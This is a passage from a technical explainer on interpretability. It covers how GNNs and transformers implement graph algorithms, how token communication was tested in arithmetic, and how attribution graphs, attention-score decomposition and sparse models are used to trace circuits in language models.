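Their last network was less tidy. It learned seven graph tasks using a shared two-layer GNN that runs repeatedly. They trained it on graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, and the table gives its accuracy on new graphs.

| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
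|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Shortest paths, Dijkstra's algorithm | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| Shortest paths, Bellman–Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Cheapest connecting tree, Prim's algorithm | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Nodes whose removal splits the graph | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Edges whose removal splits the graph | 78.7% | 88.2% |

The circuits for Dijkstra, Bellman–Ford and Prim overlapped strongly, and so did those for depth-first search and the two splitting tasks, whose standard solutions use depth-first search. He and colleagues suggest that this overlap may explain why training GNNs on related tasks together helps them. But Dijkstra, Bellman–Ford and Prim also all take edge lengths as input, and the corrupted graphs removed those lengths, so some of the overlap between their circuits could come from reading the lengths.

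Each circuit was judged by how well it reproduced the full network's answers, including the wrong ones. On depth-first search, this network fails on most of an 80-node graph, so it would be a mistake to describe a faithful circuit as depth-first search.

### Depth doesn't measure distance

In an ordinary GNN, the number of layers limits how far information can travel across the graph, so an analyst can rule out many algorithms without inspecting the weights. This limit doesn't apply to a transformer that receives the graph as text, because the graph's edges are described in the input and don't restrict which tokens can exchange information.

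Suppose a transformer has to work out whether a path of 16 edges joins two nodes. If each layer extends the path by one edge, it needs 16 layers. It can use fewer if each node's token initially stores the next node on the path. In the first layer, each token reads from the next node's token and stores the node two edges away. In the second, it reads from that node's token, which now also stores the node two edges further on, and so reaches four edges. The distance doubles with each layer, reaching 16 edges after four layers.

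Attention can even triple the distance. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analysed a simplified transformer that has no softmax and appends each layer's output to the state instead of adding it. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix with ones on its diagonal, so that an entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when two nodes are at most $k$ edges apart. Each node starts with its rows of the identity matrix $I$ and of $A$. With the simplest weights, the first layer computes

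$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,(I + A^2)\,[\,I,\; A\,] = \tfrac{1}{n}\,[\,I + A^2,\; A + A^3\,].$$

The $A^2$ comes from the attention scores, which are positive for two nodes whose neighbourhoods overlap. The value then brings in the other node's neighbourhood, which extends the reach by one more edge. After $L$ layers the reach is $3^L$ edges, so three layers are enough for the 16-edge path.

| Edges covered after | One edge per layer | Doubling | Tripling |
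|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 layers | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 4 layers | 4 | 16 | 81 |

Ye and colleagues prove that, with non-negative weights, no $L$-layer model of this kind is right on every graph whose longest shortest path has $3^L + 1$ edges. In experiments, trained two-layer models were at least 99% accurate for pairs of nodes up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models for pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

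The advantage over GNNs also appears in practice. *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) reports that transformers did better than message-passing networks at determining whether two nodes are connected, but worse on local tasks such as counting a node's edges.

### What trained transformers do

These constructions show what a transformer could do. Researchers have also looked inside trained models to see which methods they use, and have found doubling, one step per layer, and mixtures of the two.

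In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study the task of following links in a string of letters. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the first link leads to "b". The nearest "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the second link leads to "c". They prove that a causal transformer can follow $k$ links in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers, so six layers are enough for 16 links.

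Trained models came close to what the formula allows. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of links they could follow, from 2 with three layers to 16 with six. With three layers the formula allows 3 links, but the trained model's error rose sharply at 3, so training may not find every solution that exists.

To see how the six-layer model worked, Sanford and colleagues compared its attention patterns with the links in the string. One head in the first layer attended to the previous letter. In a doubling algorithm, heads in layers two to six should then attend 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 links back. The closest matches in the trained model were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. This is good evidence for something like doubling, though it rests on attention patterns alone, without patching. One head in the last layer also attended 1, 3, 5 or 7 links back, depending on how many links the model had to follow.

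The amount of training data may also affect which algorithm the same architecture learns. With only 1,000 training examples, a six-layer model seemed to follow three links, one in each of its last three layers.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, examined a six-layer transformer with no causal mask. The model is given a list of directed edges, a start node and a goal node, and must name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer, then changed node names and positions in the input to see what each of those weights depended on. They linked these attention operations into a separate computation graph for each input.

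In these graphs, each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. An attention head finds a token at the edge of that set and merges that token's set with the first, so the set can double in size in every layer. Saparov and colleagues call this path merging. It explained almost all the examples they tested in trained models, and their method didn't find it in an untrained one. However, they counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges ran along the path, and discarded attention operations that didn't fit. They acknowledge that the model could therefore have used other methods alongside path merging.

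The merges also often used smaller sets than the largest available. Larger merges were rarely needed, since the model's inputs never required looking more than 20 steps ahead and even five perfect doublings would cover 32. An analyst who expected exactly $2^\ell$ steps after layer $\ell$ would have rejected the right algorithm. The smaller merges also limited generalization, and a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but no more.

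By contrast, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a model that moves one step per layer, at least on short paths. The model is a six-layer causal transformer that reads a 16-node tree's edges, a goal and the root, then writes out the path from root to goal. It got the path right for 99.7% of unseen trees.

The first layer copies the start of each edge to the token for its end. A probe for the whole edge at that token scored 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At the edge's first token the score was only 0.19, as expected, since the causal mask prevents that token from attending to the second. The first layer also copies the goal to the last token. Each later layer then finds the edge that leads to the current node and moves one level up the tree, so six layers can move up five levels.

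To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that had the same node at a given height above the goal. If a layer's head writes only that node, its output from one tree should work equally well in the other. Swapping the outputs preserved nearly all the model's performance on paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the swap would have hurt performance if the head's output had carried other information the model needed.

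On longer paths, the same model also uses tokens that have no other remaining role, such as commas, to climb from other nodes in parallel, and then joins the pieces at the last token. Replacing the states of these tokens had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths. The last two layers also contain a fallback that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends. This small model therefore has at least three ways to choose its next step, depending on the path.

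Other models fit neither pattern. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer that finds shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors for the edges. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) identifies two main mechanisms, merging tokens and memorising structure, whose roles vary with the task and model size. *GraphGhost* (2025) traces a five-layer path-finding model and attributes its choices to associations between tokens in the prompt, not to an explicit logical structure.

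Inferring the algorithm from successive layers is also harder when a model writes out its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers on the tree task, where the model can write the path from the goal back to the root and then reverse it. Most of the algorithm's steps would then appear in the text, and a layer-by-layer reading of a single token would miss them.

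### Restricting when tokens exchange information

All these models learned a single kind of task from scratch. Listing the candidate algorithms is much harder for a pretrained language model, but an analyst can still test when tokens need to communicate. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) did this for mental arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. The model had to answer prompts such as "42 + 20 − 15 =" immediately.

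A natural guess is that the model adds the first two numbers at the second number's token, then combines the result with the third. To test whether it needs such intermediate results, Mamidanna and colleagues divided the model into three stages:

- For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The state could still reflect the kind of task, but not the other numbers in this prompt.
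- For the next two layers, the last token could read from all the others, which could read only from themselves and the start-of-text token.
- For the remaining 15 layers, the last token also could read only from itself and the start-of-text token.

They kept the start-of-text token available throughout because removing attention to it, the usual sink, was devastating.

The table's middle column gives the share of the full model's correct answers that the restricted model also got right. Multiplying the first two columns gives a lower limit on the restricted model's accuracy, since it may get some answers right that the full model gets wrong.

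| Task | Full model's accuracy | Correct answers kept | Restricted accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 88.0% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 9.2% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 74.4% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 82.2% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 85.7% |

The restricted version can't compute a partial sum at an earlier token, so the model hardly needs one there to solve A + B + C. Two layers of communication between tokens are enough. The rest of the computation happens within the last token's state, which the token graph doesn't show. The correct answer typically became readable at that token only around layer 24, several layers after the communication ended.

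The restricted model might have solved the sums in a way that the full model doesn't use. So Mamidanna and colleagues also blocked the last token's access to earlier tokens in the full model, one layer at a time, again leaving the start-of-text token accessible. Blocking layer 15 (counting from 0) caused a large drop in accuracy on every task, and blocking layer 16 reduced accuracy on all but two. The model still got 95.5% of the three-number additions right after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers. Three of the important heads each attended to a different number in the sum.

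The result generalizes poorly to other prompts and models. The restricted model kept all the correct answers when the prompt read "The sum of A and B is", but only 0.5% when the same addition was posed as a story about cookies and 0.1% when it was written as Python code. Pythia and GPT-J, two older models, needed seven or eight layers of communication and kept only 62% and 65% of their correct answers for simple addition. The experiments also required each number to be a single token, so they exclude models that split numbers into digits.

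The result depends on how the analyst blocks communication. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of isolating tokens in the early layers, including letting each token attend only to itself and the start-of-text token, and none preserved any correct answers. An analyst who tried only these would have wrongly concluded that the numbers must interact early. A successful restriction is good evidence that the blocked messages were unnecessary, but a failed one may only show that the restriction produced states unlike any that arose in training.

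### Testing rival algorithms

An analyst who probes first and explains afterwards can find an explanation for almost any pattern. It is safer to write down at least two algorithms in advance, including a shortcut, and work out what each token should hold after each layer under each one.

Suppose each node's token on a path numbered 0 to 16 gathers information about the nodes ahead of it. After three layers, the token for node 0 should contain information about nodes up to 3 if the model adds one edge per layer, and up to 8 if the distance doubles with each layer. Probes on that token should recover node 3 in either case, but node 4 only with doubling. A model may need an early layer to assemble the edges, as Brinkmann and colleagues' model did, so the growth from layer to layer is more informative than the exact distance reached by a given layer.

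The probes need testing on graphs where the shortcut and the algorithm give different answers. For example, a probe for whether a path connects two nodes can succeed by detecting that both have many edges. Testing it on a graph with two separate, dense clusters exposes this, because nodes in different clusters have many edges but no path between them.

Patching then tests whether the model uses the information. If the model doubles, the token for node 0 should read from the token for node 8 in the fourth layer. The analyst replaces node 8's state after layer three with its state from a graph where the path continues to different nodes, then checks node 0's state one layer later. Under doubling, node 0 should now point to the new nodes, while under the one-edge method it should not have changed yet. The final answer alone wouldn't distinguish the two methods, since both eventually need the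 information at node 8.

It is just as useful to swap states from two inputs that, under the hypothesis, produce the same value at some token and layer. The swap should not change the answer, and in the tree experiment it didn't.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) derives such predictions for models that track a changing arrangement of objects. One candidate algorithm finds the arrangement's parity (whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce) in a fixed number of layers and works out the rest more gradually. If a model uses it, probes for parity should reach 100% accuracy at a fixed depth, while probes for the whole arrangement should keep improving in deeper layers. Patches between inputs with the same parity should reveal only the gradual part. The analyst should report them separately from patches between inputs with different parity, because averaging the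 two would hide the difference.

### When layers and steps don't match

High accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't rule out a shortcut. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs, and it predicted connections almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind. When a graph consisted of two separate ten-node chains, the model almost never predicted all of its connections correctly, even though no path was longer than the 9 edges that two layers can handle.

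They trace this to the training data. In their simplified model, the weights split into a part that follows edges and a part that counts them. Training on connected nodes that are too far apart for the first part strengthens the second, which guesses that two nodes with many edges are connected. When they removed the graphs with paths longer than 9 from the training data, the standard transformer also handled the chains. But a one-layer model trained only on very short paths failed on longer ones within its reach. When an analyst finds a shortcut, it's therefore worth checking whether the training examples were within the model's reach before blaming the architecture.

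Several circuits may also produce the same behaviour. One sign is that removing a circuit changes little, even though the circuit works well on its own. Another is that a circuit explains some inputs but fails on others. In Brinkmann and colleagues' model, the one-step-per-layer account held in the first four layers even on long paths. Applying it to the last two layers on those paths made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. Sorting the inputs by path length revealed the separate mechanisms, which an average over all paths would have hidden.

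A gradual rise in probe accuracy can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a model completes a step in layer 3 for half the inputs and in layer 5 for the other half. The average accuracy then climbs in two stages, as if the model had done half the step in each layer. Plotting the first layer at which the probe succeeds on each input would show two separate groups. If the probe also improves slowly across many layers on individual inputs, the step is spread across those layers, and the analyst should patch them together, since changing any one may have little effect.

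## Extending the reading to large language models

El and colleagues tested Attention Graphs on models with at most two layers of two heads, so each run produced at most four attention matrices. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads, the size of Llama 3.1 70B, produces 5,120. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the causal mask leaves about 5 billion token pairs in each matrix, or about 26 trillion attention weights in total. Storing them at two bytes each would take 51 terabytes.

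Grouping tokens reduces storage. If an analyst divides the prompt into 100 spans of 1,000 tokens, each head has 5,050 pairs of spans, or about 26 million across all heads. That is still far too many to read, and averaging over a span can hide a single strong edge.

### What changes besides the size

A token state in a large model seems to hold many overlapping features. A feature is a property the model represents, such as "this word is a name" or "this line is Python code". One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than a state has coordinates, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular.

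Suppose states have two coordinates and the model has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the state with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | State | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
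|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, but two active at once are recovered at half strength, and three are not recovered at all. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. It also makes the token graph less informative, because one edge can carry many features and patching a token's state replaces all its features together.

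Researchers disagree about how much superposition there is. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, that ordinary, mostly fixable problems explain the evidence for superposition in early models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of neurons' activity) have one main function. Mowshowitz considers the work important but some reactions overblown, and warns against treating it as a jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons understood, since the two figures aren't comparable. If the estimate holds up, analysts could use neurons as nodes without first training another network to find features, though they would still have to work out how the neurons interact.

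The token graph also leaves out the MLPs, where much of the computation happens, as in the arithmetic experiments by Mamidanna and colleagues. Unlike in MINAR, an analyst of a language model has no known circuit to compare with and has to rely on interventions.

### Features as nodes

Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder to separate overlapping features. This second network rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each node of the graph is then a feature at a particular token, and each edge is one node's influence on another. Edges can now connect two nodes at the same token, so the graph can include what the MLPs do.

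In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed this into a five-step method for building attribution graphs, which they applied to an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The first is to train a replacement for the MLPs. Their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream $h^\ell$ at each layer, computes feature activities $a^\ell$, and uses these to predict the output $\hat y^\ell$ of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

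$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, h^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero, and training penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

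With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

The second step corrects the replacement for one prompt. The researchers add error terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong, and freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their original values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute it differently.

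The third step computes the edges. With everything else frozen, the edge from an active feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from $s$ to $t$ through attention heads and residual connections. The edges into a feature sum to its activity before the threshold. Suppose a feature at an earlier token has an activity of 2, a head gives that token an attention weight of 0.8, and the head's matrices turn each unit of the source into 0.5 units of the target. The edge is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. If another feature at the receiving token adds 0.3 and an error term adds 0.1, the target gets 1.2 in all.

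Pruning comes fourth. With 235 features at each of 20 tokens, there are 4,700 nodes and about 11 million pairs. To find the nodes that matter, the researchers take the sizes of the edges, scale those entering each node to add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $A$. The total influence along routes of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

This resembles attention rollout, except that it traces routes between features. Because the calculation ignores signs, two edges with weights of 5 and −5 can both look important even though they cancel.

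The table shows how different pruning thresholds affect the graph for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. Completeness is the share of influential nodes' inputs that the graph explains. Inputs from error terms and pruned nodes count as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

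A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output could not be traced to the prompt.

The last step tests the graph by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for 9 should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but it gave 91. The separation into paths seems right, though the graph doesn't predict every digit.

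Across many pairs of features, the influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when the first was removed. The graph is therefore a reasonable guide to which features matter, but it's less reliable across many layers. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected replacement and the original had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

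The case studies are also weaker tests than they may seem, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of related features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also held attention fixed during these interventions, so the tests couldn't reveal a feature that works by redirecting attention.

Error terms sometimes hide the whole explanation. When the researchers asked Haiku to write malware, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graph also omits inactive features unless the analyst adds them by hand, even when another feature matters because it keeps them inactive.

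### Why a token received attention

An attribution graph shows what a message contained and how it was used at the receiving token. But because attention is frozen, it doesn't show how the model selects which edges of the token graph to use, as in the earlier example of Aunt Sally.

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B", which is true but doesn't explain how the model selected B as the correct option.

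Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting the attention score into pairs of features. They write each token state as a sum of features with activities $a_{if}$ and directions $u_f$, plus a bias and an error. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ as before, and leaving out the scaling, the score is

$$h_i^\top M h_j = \sum_{f,g} a_{if}\, a_{jg}\, \big(u_f^\top M u_g\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

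For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppose the general tendency adds 1 to the score of option B, the multiple-choice context adds 2, and the other two options score 0. Option B then gets $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or 91%, of the attention among the three options. Without the context's contribution, it gets 58%. They supported their explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features at option B and adding them to another option, which changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

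The analyst also needs to know which heads carried an edge. When two features are many layers apart, there may be too many possible chains of heads between them to list. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They can then attribute a share of the edge to each head. But the edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

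With this method, the researchers found an algorithm they hadn't expected. When Haiku correctly answers "Yes" to whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" because the two fit. Another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No". The researchers had guessed that the model first recalls the banana's colour and then compares, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads appeared to check "18+5=23", again with no clear evidence that the model had first worked out the sum. An analyst who looked only for the expected intermediate result would have missed this algorithm.

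With 235 active features at each of two tokens, splitting the scores leaves 55,225 pairs of features to examine for every head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this complexity by finding a few interpretable directions in the space that queries and keys share. A token gets a high score when its key and the other token's query line up along these directions.

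Several heads may also perform one function together, so examining any single head in isolation is misleading. Anthropic's *Progress on Attention* (2025) describes a replacement for attention layers in which each feature has its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. In graph terms, edge types then correspond to features, and several heads may contribute to the same type.

Score attribution also helps explain odd-looking edges. Anthropic's *HeadVis* (2026) describes a head that, in a poem, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This looks like attention to punctuation on a token graph, but the feature pairs show that the head responds to the "-ea" sound at the ends of lines.

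### Training models with fewer edges

The alternative is to make the model itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. At the same prediction error, circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models.

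One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP marks the opening quote and records whether it is single or double. A later head attends to that quote and copies its type to the last token. The circuit has nine connections. Performance on the task is preserved when everything outside the circuit is fixed at average values, but falls severely when the circuit is removed.

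Weight sparsity simplifies the component graph but leaves the token graph complete. For example, another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One head attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal that is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A later head compares the average with a threshold. The simplified circuit has four connections when written as weights, but the first head still uses an edge from every token in the context.

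The circuit also has the weakness of averages described earlier, because it measures the proportion of tokens that are opening brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly uses two closing brackets. Among 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, so the model wrongly uses one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model by making lists longer. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too. In this case, a known limitation of message passing predicted the behaviour of a trained language model, although the model was small.

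*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the reading to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble getting beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect to train a leading model this way.

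They also tried using a sparse model to interpret an existing dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between the two models' states. Changing the quote type in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to use the other quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are early results from four-layer models.

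Removing edges from the token graph hurts prediction much less. Using the retraining method described earlier, Draye and colleagues let GPT-2's prediction loss rise from 3.48 to about 3.50 and OLMo-7B's from 2.25 to about 2.29, which raised perplexity by about 2% and 4%.

In return, the sparse models had smaller circuits, with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges, depending on the task, needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9. In the toy model for two-digit addition, sparse attention revealed a previously obscure algorithm in which the first layer attends to the digits to be added and the second attends to the carry only when there is one.

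| | Sparse weights | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A new model | An existing model |
| What remains | About 0.1% of weights in the sparsest models | 0.22% of attention edges in GPT-2, 0.44% in OLMo-7B |
| Reduction in circuit connections | About 16 times | 5.4 to 97 times |
| Cost | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power | Loss higher by about 0.02 to 0.04 |

The two reductions aren't directly comparable, since one counts nonzero weights and the other counts attention edges.

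Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to explain. In GPT-2, Draye and colleagues needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an average edge between features. Computing these contributions took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

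It's unclear whether this much sparsity would be enough for long prompts. Draye and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. If a model kept 0.44% of its edges at 100,000 tokens, each head would still have about 22 million edges. The share might well fall as prompts get longer, but someone would have to measure it. The method also leaves the MLPs as dense as before.

### What researchers have read in production models

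Most of the detailed results for a production model concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now an old model. Researchers have traced parts of its arithmetic, factual recall and handling of multiple-choice questions, one prompt at a time. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the tracing method available for open-weight models, describes the resulting graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps.

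Work on newer models has focused more on what their states represent. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability papers, lists an April 2026 study that found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they affect its outputs. A May paper explains how Claude was trained to describe its internal states in ordinary language. A July paper reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing.

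These findings are more informative about the nodes than about the edges, because it is easier to show that a feature affects an answer than to find every step between the prompt and that answer. None of this work gives a complete circuit for a production model, or even one that explains all of the model's behaviour on a single ordinary prompt.

Even with good features, the number of activations to interpret remains a problem. A short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them, according to Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. The update describes sparse autoencoders that work with averages over whole conversation turns. This reduces the number of activations, but the averages don't show which token had each feature.

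General rules are harder still to find. The transcoder's weights connect features in the same way on every prompt, so in principle they could show how a model works overall. But Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between features that are never active together, and these weights have no effect. Filtering the weights by how often features occur together made them easier to read, but it can also remove real connections in which one feature prevents another from becoming active.

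### Choosing a graph

The choice depends on whether the analyst wants to know where information came from, which parts of the model a task needs, or which concepts led to a particular answer.

| | Token graph | Head-level circuit | Feature graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Tokens or spans | Heads and MLPs | Features at particular tokens |
| Best question | Which parts of the prompt affected the answer? | Which components does this task need? | Which concepts led to this answer? |
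| Main requirement | A prompt and suitable replacements for its parts | Many matched prompts | A trained dictionary of features |
| Main gap | What the messages contained and what the MLPs did | What else the same components do | Why attention went where it did, unless the analyst also splits the scores |
| Signs of error | Removing "unimportant" edges changes the answer | The circuit fails when the prompts are reworded | Large error terms, or interventions with unexpected effects |

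An error in a feature graph can be hard to notice because the labels make the graph look convincing. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled some addition features, even though they could check every pair of two-digit numbers. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Testing the label on cases chosen to contradict it, such as 7 + 8, would expose this mistake.

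Another warning sign is a graph with one strong edge from a word in the prompt to the same word in the answer. The analyst should then split the attention scores of the heads that carried the edge. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers public software that includes this kind of tracing.

For a long prompt, it makes sense to start with tokens and use the more detailed graphs later. Suppose a model misreads a contract of 100,000 tokens. The analyst can replace half of the contract with neutral text, check whether the mistake remains, and keep halving the part responsible. If the cause is in one place, 17 rounds will narrow it to a single token. If the same information appears twice, the analyst has to replace both copies together, as with duplicate edges.

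The next step is to build a shorter prompt that produces the same mistake and look there for the heads or features responsible. With fewer tokens to attend to, the model may make the same mistake for a different reason. To check, the analyst can repeat the most important interventions on the full contract.
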